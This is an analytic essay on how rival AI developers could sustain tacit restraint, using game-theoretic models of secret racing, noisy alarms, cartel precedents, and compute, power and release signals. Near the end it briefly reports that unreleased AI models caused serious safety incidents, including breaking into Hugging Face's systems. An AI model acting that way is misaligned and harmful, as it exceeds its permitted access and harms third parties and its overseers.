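Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, with a hazard λ that is constant whenever capability is above the safe level. Pacing is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. With a = 1.5 + λ and b = 2 + λ, the value of a secret race simplifies to

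B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b)exp(−aL).

As the discovery lag L grows, B(L) rises from 1/b, the value of racing openly from the beginning, toward 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never finds out. The longest tolerable lag is the value of L at which B(L) equals 0.4.

| Hazard λ | Both race openly (1/b) | Secret race never discovered (1/a) | Longest tolerable lag L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
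| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

With a hazard of 0.75 and a lag of 0.5, for example, secret racing is worth 0.418, more than the 0.4 from pacing, so the firms cannot sustain pacing. If they race instead, they get 0.364 each. Halving the lag to 0.25 reduces the value of secret racing to 0.398, and pacing becomes possible again. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access.

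The lead behind these numbers is small. At a hazard of 0.75, a lag of 0.27 gives the deviator a lead of 0.13 units of capability. While both survive, that lead raises the deviator's profits by about 14 per cent compared with an even race and reduces its rival's by about 23 per cent.

The lags are in the model's own units of time, which do not convert into months. With r = 3, profits one unit ahead have only 5 per cent of the weight of profits today. For a company that gives next year's profits a weight of 0.9, profits would have to be about 28 years away to have so little weight. If one unit were 28 years, a lag of 0.27 would be more than seven years. But a firm racing against a rival that stood still would then take 28 years to multiply its profits by 7.4, which is far too slow for frontier AI. The numbers therefore illustrate how the lag and the hazard interact, but cannot be used to estimate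 how many months of secrecy real developers could tolerate.

L* is more informative when compared with the average wait for a disaster if the firms race, which is 1/λ. The tolerable lag is about a twentieth of that wait when the hazard is 0.6, a fifth when it is 0.75 and more than half when it is 0.9. Pacing is therefore most vulnerable to secrecy when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Developers that disagree about the danger will also disagree about the tolerable lag, so a developer that thinks the risk is modest may be tempted to race secretly at a lag that its more worried rival considers harmless.

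Greater patience helps less than it does in the 5-3-1-0 game, where sufficiently patient developers can tolerate any finite lag. They can't do so here because a patient firm also puts more weight on the permanent lead it would gain. At a hazard of 0.75, halving the discount rate r from 3 to 1.5 raises the tolerable lag from 0.27 to 0.63. But Fudenberg and Koh's model requires r to be greater than α − β, which is 1 here, and the tolerable lag rises only to about 1.15 as r approaches 1. Faster progress on safety raises the tolerable lag substantially. With r at 3, increasing g from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it from 0.27 to 0.83, because a deviator gains less ground on a rival that is pacing faster.

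The example is simpler than the general result because it assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard rises as capability moves further beyond safety, the effective hazard can be below (1 − g)α while the actual hazard eventually exceeds it. Proposition 4 doesn't determine what happens in that case. Pacing in the middle case depends on the threat to race, but racing would become so dangerous that a firm might refuse to carry out that threat.

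### When the lag varies or other rivals are watching

Both firms in the model know exactly how long a secret will last. In practice, the existence of Mythos Preview leaked before its announcement, while Model 2 might have stayed unknown indefinitely if Anthropic had not disclosed it. Uncertainty about when rivals will find out can help restraint. Suppose the discount factor in the 5-3-1-0 game is 0.88 and discovery always takes six rounds. Then δ^L is 0.46, and A races. If discovery is instead equally likely to take one round or eleven, the average lag is still six, but the average value of δ^L is 0.56, and A holds back because the chance of early discovery lowers its expected gain from racing by more than the chance of late discovery raises it.

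This advantage disappears if the developer chooses the lag. A company that plans to race can postpone a release, limit how many staff know about a model, or never offer it for sale. These options can only make deviation more attractive. Leaks support restraint because the developer does not control them, so better internal security would remove some of that restraint even if the company improved it for other reasons.

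Adding developers has mixed effects. In Ivaldi and colleagues' price-setting market with no lag, the threshold rises from 1/2 with two sellers to 2/3 with three, because each seller has a smaller share of the profits to protect and more to take from the others. With a six-month lag, the annual threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.44. Han and colleagues likewise find that safe behaviour is harder to sustain with more teams, because a single unsafe team can win the race.

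But a larger group also contains more observers. Kinateder analyzes a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 4, which drops to 2 when one of the others retaliates and to 1 when both do. If everyone sees the defection immediately, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/3. If one of the other two learns of it a round late, the threshold rises to 0.41. However late that player learns, the threshold never exceeds 1/2, because the better-informed player has already cut the defector's payoff from 4 to 2. A single well-informed rival could therefore restrain a secretive developer, provided that the rival responds promptly and is strong enough to impose a significant loss by itself.

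The damage from a given lag may also grow over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have a fixed top speed, so a secret race of a given length always produces the same lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two countries that both keep adding computing power. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen frontier. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months. With Gan's assumed monitoring costs, the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months, when the time to catch up falls below 6.89 months. Halving those costs extends the agreement to 31.8 months.

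The figures come from an illustrative scenario in which computing power doubles every six months, and they concern states with an agreement, not companies with a tacit understanding. The mechanism would apply to companies too. If developers hold back while their data centres continue to grow, a six-month detection lag that was tolerable in the first year may be too long by the third. The problem is worse between close rivals. At the start of the pause in Gan's scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12.

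### What counts before deployment, and what a release reveals

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden AI model brings in no revenue and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. Real internal models can already be useful to their developers, which makes secret racing more attractive than B(L) indicates. But secret racing is less attractive if an undeployed model can cause a disaster, because the deviator then risks its existing profits from the first day of the race, well before the new model brings in any revenue. Which effect is larger depends on the model and how its developer uses it. Secrecy will be particularly tempting to a developer that expects large benefits and little danger from using a model internally.

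Fudenberg and Koh also assume that information is exact once it arrives. When a firm deploys a model, its rival learns the exact capability reached at that point in development. Over successive deployments, the rival can trace the firm's whole path and detect even a slight deviation from steady pacing. Real releases are noisy signals, so if rivals wait for proof before they punish, a deviator gains more time and the effective lag is longer than the time to release.

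## Punishing on noisy signals that everyone sees

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats secret price-cutting as a problem of information. A seller rarely sees what its rival charges a particular customer. It sees customers leave, but some would have left even if the rival had not cut its price.

Stigler calculated how much business a secret price-cutter could win before its rivals had grounds for suspicion. Suppose ten sellers share 100 buyers, and a buyer normally returns to the same seller nine times in ten. The price-cutter could raise its sales by 5.4 per cent by taking buyers from any one rival, and that rival could still attribute its losses to chance. Doing this to all nine rivals would raise its sales by about 50 per cent. If the nine pooled their information, the gain would fall to about 29 per cent.

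Stigler argued that sellers who detect cheating slowly or incompletely have to set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that cheating is not very tempting. He also thought collusion was less feasible when rivals lack a clear joint policy to follow, and he gave the choice of research directions as an example of a hopelessly vague policy. AI developers also detect cheating slowly or incompletely, and they too lack a clear joint policy.

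### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled the problem as a repeated game. Each firm secretly chooses how much to produce, and all of them see the same market price. The price falls when any firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak, and no firm observes demand directly. The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce as much as they would without collusion. After a fixed time, they restrict output again.

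In Green and Porter's model, no firm ever overproduces if the punishment is severe enough. Every firm then knows that a low price can only mean weak demand, yet they start the price war anyway. During the price war, each firm does best to produce more because the others are doing so. If the firms excused low prices, any of them could overproduce without penalty and blame weak demand, so they accept occasional price wars to keep the threat credible.

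In their example, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger each week and a price war lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, a cartel that the two economists think fits their model well. Someone watching the railways might have taken each price war for the collapse of another attempt to collude. An observer of AI developers could likewise mistake an occasional burst of racing for the collapse of restraint, when it might be part of what sustains restraint the rest of the time.

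Green and Porter assume that the firms chose the trigger for punishment by explicit agreement. They accept that a tacit understanding is logically possible, but think it unnatural for a scheme that needs such close coordination. Developers without an agreement would have to converge on both the trigger and the length of the punishment.

### An alarm for A and B

Suppose A and B both hear a public alarm, such as an independent tester's report of an unexpectedly large jump in capability. In each round, the alarm sounds with probability p if both hold back and with a higher probability q if one races. They have no other evidence of racing. As with secret racing, B cannot yet see the damage when A races alone. Under a grim trigger, both hold back until the first alarm and then race forever.

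Let V be what a developer can expect from this arrangement, expressed as an average per round. (On this scale, holding back forever is worth 3, and racing forever is worth 1.) The current round has a weight of 1 − δ and everything after it a weight of δ, so

V = 3(1 − δ) + δ[(1 − p)V + p × 1],

which rearranges to

V − 1 = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δp).

If A races for one round, it gains 2 in that round, or 2(1 − δ) on the per-round scale. But it also raises the chance of an alarm by q − p, and an alarm reduces the value of its future from V to 1. A holds back if

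δ(q − p)(V − 1) ≥ 2(1 − δ).

Substituting the expression for V − 1 gives δ(q − p) ≥ 1 − δ + δp, and therefore

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p).

A perfect alarm, with p = 0 and q = 1, gives the original threshold of 1/2. If the alarm sounds 10 per cent of the time when both hold back and 50 per cent of the time when one races, the threshold is 0.77. If the second figure falls to 20 per cent, the threshold is 1, so no amount of patience is enough.

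False alarms enter the formula twice, as 2p, because they reduce how much racing raises the chance of punishment and also shorten the period of restraint that a developer would put at risk by racing.

B can't deter A by responding only to alarms it believes. If the threat works, A never races, so B should believe that every alarm is false. B would then forgive them all, and A could race and collect 5 in every round.

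### Punishing less

At a discount factor of 0.9, the grim trigger deters racing when p is 0.1 and q is 0.5. But V is only about 2.05, because the first false alarm comes after ten rounds on average and ends restraint permanently. Greater patience lowers V further, since a patient developer gives more weight to the long period of racing that follows.

| Discount factor | Average payoff under a grim trigger | Best symmetric payoff |
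|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.05 | 2.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 2.50 |

The grim trigger is harsher than it needs to be. At 0.9, an alarm deters racing if it lowers a developer's future average by at least 0.56, and the grim trigger lowers it by 1.05. A and B could instead race for five rounds after an alarm and then resume holding back. Five rounds is the shortest punishment that deters racing, and it raises the average payoff to 2.46. They can reach 2.5 by ignoring about one alarm in ten, chosen by a lottery that both can see. Even with the five-round punishment, two developers that never cheat will spend a third of their time racing in the long run.

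No symmetric arrangement, meaning one in which both developers always do the same thing, can do better than 2.5. To see why, let x be the cost of an alarm to each developer, measured against a single round's payoff. Racing gains 2 and raises the chance of paying x by q − p, so x has to be at least 2/(q − p). But developers that hold back still pay x with probability p in every round. The least they can lose to false alarms is therefore 2p/(q − p) a round. Writing ℓ for the likelihood ratio, q/p, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if someone has raced, the best symmetric payoff is

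3 − 2/(ℓ − 1).

This is 2.5 when ℓ is 5 and about 2.9 when ℓ is 20. When ℓ is 2 it is 1, which is no better than racing.

The formula agrees with a result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0 from mutual defection and π from mutual cooperation, and a lone defector gets an extra g. The best symmetric payoff is π − g/(ℓ − 1). In the game between A and B, subtracting 1 from every payoff makes joint racing worth 0 and makes π and g both equal to 2. Adding the 1 back gives the formula above.

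The formula does not depend on patience, although restraint is possible only if δ is at least 1/(1 + q − 2p). When a noisy alarm triggers punishment of both developers, they therefore lose something to false alarms however patient they are. With a known delay and no noise, sufficiently patient developers still get the full 3.

A rare alarm requires more patience than a common one with the same ratio. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.05, ℓ is still 5 and the best payoff is still 2.5, but the minimum discount factor rises from 0.77 to 0.97, because an alarm that so seldom catches anyone has to carry a very heavy penalty. If developers can choose how large a jump in capability counts as an alarm, a stricter standard can raise the best payoff but require more patience. Suppose it cuts p from 0.1 to 0.01 and q from 0.5 to 0.2. The alarm then misses most of the racing it used to catch, but the best payoff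 rises from 2.5 to about 2.9, provided that the discount factor is at least 0.85.

A stronger temptation to race means that restraint requires better evidence. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 5, the 2 in the formula would become 6, and restraint would be worthwhile only with a likelihood ratio above 4. Developers can reduce the temptation by following Stigler's advice to collude modestly when enforcement is weak. If A and B aim only for a slight slowdown, with a payoff of 2.5 each, the gain from racing alone is 1. With an equally informative alarm, the best payoff is then 2.5 − 1/(ℓ − 1). At a ratio of 5 this is 2.25, so the developers would do better to aim for full restraint. At a ratio of 2 it is 1.5, while full restraint is worth no more than racing. Developers with poor evidence about each other may therefore be able to sustain a small slowdown but not a large one.

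These probabilities are illustrative. The real ones depend on how well racing can be inferred from observable things such as data-centre construction. The calculation also assumes that both developers see the warning signal.

### Finding out who raced

So far, A and B have punished each other equally after every alarm, because the alarm doesn't indicate which of them raced. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) showed that sufficiently patient players can avoid almost all of the loss from false alarms if the public signals help identify who deviated. This requires that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public signals as a deviation by the other. The alarm doesn't meet this requirement, because it sounds with probability q whichever of them raced.

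The formal condition, restated in a later *Erratum* that corrects one step of the proof, also rules out any signal with only two possible outcomes when each player has two choices. Separating "nobody raced", "A raced" and "B raced" takes at least three outcomes, which an alarm that names a developer would provide.

Suppose each developer is named with probability 0.1 if it holds back and 0.5 if it races, whatever the other does. A developer that is named pays the other 5. Racing gains a developer 2 but raises its expected payment by 0.4 × 5 = 2, so neither is better off racing. While both hold back, each pays and receives an average of 0.5 a round, so each keeps the full payoff of 3 on average. False alarms still happen, but they only move money from one developer to the other.

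A named developer will pay if the alternative is the end of restraint, since it would then lose 18 at a discount factor of 0.9. Targeting also helps when the evidence is weak. If racing raises the chance of being named only to 0.2, the payment has to be 20, and the developers will make it if their discount factor is at least 0.91. With the same probabilities but an alarm that named nobody, restraint could not be sustained however patient the developers were.

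Rivals with a tacit understanding are unlikely to send each other money. A developer under suspicion could instead hold back for a round while the other raced. It would lose 3 and its rival would gain 2, so together they would lose 1, compared with 4 in a round of joint racing. But the suspected developer may be innocent, and it would have to let its rival overtake it. A lead in AI can last, so it might never catch up, and it would need to be very confident that its rival would stop after one round.

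Targeting punishment at individual players matters more as the number of players grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated games with many players* found that cooperation in large groups requires much more demanding conditions if the players' payoffs have to rise and fall together.

### Public sales and hidden prices

The closest parallel from economics is a market in which everyone knows how much each firm sells but not what it charges. Several price-fixing cartels have formed in such markets, including one in lysine, an animal feed ingredient. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) examines whether the threat of a price war could hold such a cartel together.

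Suppose two firms start a price war whenever either of them gets more than 70 per cent of the market. If one firm undercuts the other, it becomes more likely to exceed 70 per cent, and its rival becomes less likely to. For a small price cut, starting from equal prices, these effects cancel exactly, so the chance of a price war stays the same. The threat of a price war therefore does not deter such cuts, and the firms cannot keep prices above the competitive level however patient they are.

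The exact result assumes that total demand is fixed and that sales respond smoothly to differences in price. Harrington and Skrzypacz find that the firms can sustain a little collusion if total demand responds slightly to price. This problem does not arise in Green and Porter's model, because overproduction by any firm lowers the market price they all share and makes a price war more likely.

AI developers could easily choose a trigger with the same flaw. Suppose A and B start out even and tacitly agree to race whenever the gap between their best released models becomes too large. If A speeds up slightly, A becomes more likely to open a large lead and B becomes less likely to. With symmetric noise, these changes cancel, so the trigger would do little to deter a slight acceleration. A trigger based on the absolute level of the frontier would work more like Green and Porter's price, since racing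 by either developer pushes the frontier up. But the developers could target the punishment only if they had evidence about who had moved ahead.

Some real cartels aimed punishment at the firms that sold too much. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that firms can sustain high prices if those that sell more than their share compensate those that sell less, because a price-cutter then has to hand over what it gains. In the citric acid and vitamins cartels, a firm that had sold too much would buy from one that had sold too little, at an inflated price. At a meeting of the lysine cartel in 1994, an executive of the agricultural company Archer Daniels Midland said that if his firm was assured of its 67,000 tons, he didn't care what price the others charged.

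These cartels had meetings, sales quotas and, for citric acid, an international accounting firm to audit the members' reports. Developers practicing tacit restraint have none of these. They might be able to tell who has moved ahead, but without an agreement they have no quotas to measure that lead against and no settled way to compensate each other.

### Secret price cuts in the laboratory

In *Collusion with secret price cuts*, Feinberg and Snyder (2002) tested how people behave when they can't tell cheating from bad luck. They anonymously paired 16 undergraduates in two sessions of eight. In each round, each student chose one of three prices. If both chose the collusive price, each earned 75 cents. If one undercut the other, the undercutter earned 100 cents and the partner earned nothing. If both chose the undercutting price, each earned 25 cents. The third option was a punishment price,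 which left both with nothing.

The students first played a version in which they saw their partner's choices. They then changed partners and played at least 18 rounds in which they saw only their own earnings. After round 18, a die roll decided whether the game continued, with a two-thirds chance each time. In rounds 10 and 16, demand vanished and everyone earned nothing. The students knew such shocks would happen about 10 to 15 per cent of the time. In the first session, the experimenters announced each shock after it happened, so students could work out whether their partner had undercut them. In the second session, the experimenters never announced shocks, so a student who earned nothing might have been undercut or hit by a shock.

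In the session where shocks were announced, students chose the collusive price 68 per cent of the time, exactly as often as in the first game, and their earnings barely changed. In the session where shocks were secret, students chose it 21 per cent of the time, down 31 percentage points from the same students' earlier rate. Their average earnings fell from 39.5 cents a round to 25.8, close to the 25 cents they would have earned by constantly undercutting each other.

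In theory, a single round of punishment after each bad result could have sustained collusion in both sessions. The students understood punishment. Only 6 per cent of their choices were the punishment price, but 77 per cent of those came straight after a partner had undercut them. The partner then returned to the collusive price about half the time.

In the second session, most of the collusion had disappeared before the first shock arrived, so false alarms did not destroy it. Just before the two shocks, the students chose the collusive price in only two of 16 cases. Knowing that cheating could be mistaken for bad luck seems to have been enough to discourage collusion. With only four pairs in each condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the pattern fits Farrell's point that a strategy can be an equilibrium without people reaching it.

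Noisy information undermined collusion less in a field experiment by List and Price, reported in *Conspiracies and secret price discounts in the marketplace*. Sellers who could conspire but saw only imperfect signals of each other's prices ended up between the competitive outcome and the outcome reached with full information. The students in Feinberg and Snyder's experiment could not conspire, since they did not know who their partners were.

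## What compute, energy use and releases reveal

A developer that wants to know whether a rival is racing has to rely on outside signs, such as the chips the rival buys, the data centres it fills and the models it releases. A sign can support tacit restraint if it is much more likely to appear when the rival is racing than when it is not, and appears soon enough for others to respond. Most public evidence shows only how fast a developer could go.

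### Chips and spending

Chipmakers don't publish lists of who uses their chips, so outsiders have to estimate this. The research organisation Epoch AI first estimates total sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It then divides the chips among their owners. For Nvidia's chips, it takes analysts' estimates of each large cloud company's share and adjusts them slightly if the companies' capital spending suggests a different figure. Finally, it estimates who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

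Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives results for five developers at the end of 2025. The results are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated computing power.

| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90 per cent range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
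| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

DeepMind's range is especially wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses. Google could speed up DeepMind's work without buying new chips by moving some from its advertising systems. Such a transfer would be better evidence of racing than a purchase, but it would not appear in any sales figure.

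Epoch AI published these estimates on 9 September 2026, more than eight months after the date they describe. Anyone can read them, but some developers may know more. Epoch AI relies on the research that analysts make public and warns that its work is no substitute for proprietary research.

### What the chips are used for

A developer can switch the same chips between serving customers, running experiments and training a successor. According to Epoch AI, a developer with a million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Some computing is less flexible. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total to run Claude for their own customers, and Anthropic may be unable to switch those chips to research.

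The most detailed public breakdown of spending is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users) and about $5 billion on research and development, including $3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research. The research figure is uncertain because OpenAI reported $1 billion after spreading the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the reported amount.

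Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released. The other nine-tenths paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work, which can include training models that are never released.

Final training runs also took a minority of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, or about 12 per cent for MiniMax without its video models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

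A rival that estimated the computing used to train every model OpenAI released would account for about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. Training an unreleased successor could easily fit within the rest. But a large remainder is not suspicious in itself, because MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish most of their models, also used most of their research computing for something other than final training runs.

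Newer figures show that research spending can grow even as its share of computing falls, so the share alone can mislead. Research and development fell from nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's computing to about half in 2025, with inference making up the rest. But OpenAI's total spending more than doubled, so the amount spent on research and development rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

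By contrast, Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third of it estimated to have gone to serving customers. The research share rules out current demand as Anthropic's main reason for buying chips. It does not show whether the company was racing or holding back, because safety research also needs chips, and a developer that was holding back might spend heavily on it.

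### A large purchase and a small update

Plans for future computing are even harder to interpret. Accounts of Anthropic's filings before its share sale give very different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives the lowest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, cites $895.4 billion from an amended filing. The totals may cover different contracts, but any of them is enough to worry a rival.

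Large compute contracts also have an ordinary commercial explanation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to pay for computing while its customers are free to leave. A developer that signs contracts this large is betting on demand, and it might make the same bet even if it were limiting the pace of its research.

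The $5 billion of short-term computing in Rijo's headline looks more urgent. It helped turn Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 into a loss of $567 million in the third. Either a race with other developers or a shortage of capacity for customers could explain renting chips at short notice, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is consistent with heavy customer demand.

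Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is racing, and then learns that A has bought a very large amount of computing power. B estimates that a racing developer would make such a purchase 60 per cent of the time and a pacing developer 50 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1.2. In 100 such situations, A would be racing in 20 and would make the purchase in 12 of those. It would be pacing in the other 80 and would make the purchase in 40 of those. Racing accounts for 12 of the 52 purchases, so B should now put the chance that A is racing at about 23 per cent.

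The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.2 gives 0.3 to 1, and 0.3/1.3 is again about 23 per cent. If the ratio were 5, B's belief would rise to 56 per cent.

Even if each purchase were independent evidence, it would take eight such purchases to push B's belief past 50 per cent. They would not be independent, because a single plan to serve more customers could explain all eight. B would learn equally little if A bought nothing, since the ratio would be 40/50 and B's belief would fall only to about 17 per cent.

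The 60 and 50 per cent figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real frequencies. But if they are roughly right, a chip purchase is a poor trigger for punishment, because their ratio is only 1.2, and restraint between A and B needed a ratio above 2 even when both saw the same alarm.

### Data centres and power

A large data centre is hard to hide. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and before a site opens, permits and requests for grid connections can reveal how much power it will need. Rivals can therefore learn about new capacity long before anyone has trained a model there.

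Developers watch each other's power capacity. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's own 1.9 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this estimate but puts a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW around it, partly because OpenAI may be biased about a competitor.

Spending data suggest a wider gap. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 per cent as much as OpenAI. Both comparisons could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if it paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon and Google design themselves. A rival would care much more about a late surge than a discount, but couldn't tell from the two totals which it was.

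Estimating computing power from electrical power adds further uncertainty. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW and then 1.9 GW, but its computing power roughly quadrupled each year because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB200 does nearly 1.8 times as much per watt as the H100. An outsider who knows a company's power capacity but not its mix of chips can easily misjudge its computing power, especially as new chips go into service 1.5 to 6 months after Nvidia records the sale. It is also somewhat unclear whether OpenAI's figures cover only its computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. These uncertainties are why the estimate for OpenAI ranges from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100 equivalents even though the company disclosed its power capacity.

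Outsiders also have to work out whose models a data center runs. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips and more than 600 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Press reports widely agree that Amazon built it for Anthropic. A second large Amazon site, in Mississippi, probably serves Anthropic too, but Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic is the only user. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which both compete with SpaceX's own AI developer.

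Even when outsiders know the site and the model, their estimates of training cost can span a wide range. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already released. It estimated that training took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Combining the lowest figures gives a cost of about $130 million, while combining the highest gives about $1.2 billion.

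Even an exact measure of energy use would be a weak guide to capability, because researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. If new methods halve the computing needed for a given result each year, then after two years a developer whose power use stays constant can do what would once have taken four times as much computing. Its steady electricity use would look like restraint even though its capability was growing quickly.

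OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. Much of the improvement came from post-training, which refines a model after its initial training. A rival that used the compute in the final training runs to rank the two models by capability would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, but outsiders have even less information about the experiments than about the final runs.

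Internal models could further weaken the link between a developer's progress and its use of compute and energy. If a developer uses an unreleased model to discover better training methods, its progress can speed up without new chips or extra power. Rivals that rely on energy use to detect racing would then be most likely to miss it when AI was doing much of the research.

### Releases and quiet periods

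A release gives rivals a model they can test for themselves, and they all get it at the same time. Its scores set a lower bound on what the developer can do, because a company can release less than its best model but cannot release more. (A developer can inflate a score by tuning a model to a particular test, so the bound is safest when a model does well on many tests.)

A developer's true capability may be much higher than its releases suggest. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the public would not get this model for months. Anyone who judged OpenAI's mathematical ability by GPT-5 would have underestimated it, even on launch day. Outsiders knew this only because OpenAI had announced the stronger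 result.

The rate at which released models' scores improve can mislead rivals about a developer's progress, because the gap between two releases depends on how long the developer held each model back. Suppose a developer's scores improve by one point a month. It releases one model six months after finishing it, and the next only one month after finishing it. If the releases are five months apart, the developer finished the models ten months apart, so it appears to have gained ten points in five months, twice its actual rate.

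A developer that is racing can use the same effect to look slow. If it gains two points a month but lengthens the wait before release from one month to six, two models finished five months apart come out ten months apart, and rivals see a gain of only one point a month. They would eventually see the true pace, because the developer can't keep lengthening the wait without falling behind in the market, but by then the developer may have a substantial lead.

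Gaps between releases are even more ambiguous. The developer may have slowed its research, a training run may have failed, or a finished model may still be in testing. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Rivals should therefore expect longer gaps from OpenAI even if its research continues at the same speed.

A long gap between releases may also be getting harder to interpret. When developers built models mainly to sell them, a delay usually meant lost revenue, so a long gap suggested that the developer had nothing better to offer. But if a model is worth more to a developer for doing research than for selling, a developer in a race could stop releasing models just as its progress accelerates. Rivals that can't tell which explanation applies have little reason to revise their estimate of the developer's progress up or down.

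### Results and accidents

Developers have also shown publicly what their unreleased models can do. In October and November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced major mathematical results. Anthropic's model proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of proofs.

Proofs are good evidence of capability because mathematicians can check them. Publishing a proof in number theory also reveals little about how to build a better model, whereas publishing a new training method would directly help competitors. Developers therefore have the most reason to publish in fields that matter least to a rival judging the pace of AI research. Some of the ability shown may carry over to AI research, but the rival can't infer that a developer is weak in fields where it has published nothing.

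Developers also leave most of their models' failures unpublished. A rival that sees 300 proofs doesn't know whether the model attempted 400 problems or 40,000. If it attempted 400, it is reliable enough that the developer could use it for research on its next model. With 40,000 attempts, the model may succeed only occasionally and at great expense.

People can often treat silence as bad news, because anyone with good news would share it. A restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene rating probably has a poor one. This reasoning fails when a developer has several audiences. An impressive result attracts investors and recruits, but it may convince rivals that the developer has been racing. A developer that publishes nothing may have nothing to show, or it may care more about how its rivals would respond than about attracting investors and recruits.

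If a developer gets a result years before anyone expected it, rivals should still think it more likely that the developer is racing. How much more likely depends on what steady progress would have produced, and there is no agreed forecast of that. Mills writes that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers. If researchers' forecasts were that poor, rivals cannot easily distinguish a developer that sped up from one that was surprised by its own success.

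Developers have less control over what accidents reveal, because they don't plan them. According to Mills, unreleased models caused several of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An incident like this shows rivals that an internal model exists, that someone was running it, and that it could get into another company's systems, which is more than they could learn from a proof.

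But accidents depend on carelessness as well as capability. A pacing developer with a badly built test environment may have several accidents while a racing developer with strong containment has none. News of an accident can also be slow to spread, because the developer is often the first to know and may decide when others find out, unless the victim traces the attack.

### Filings and staff

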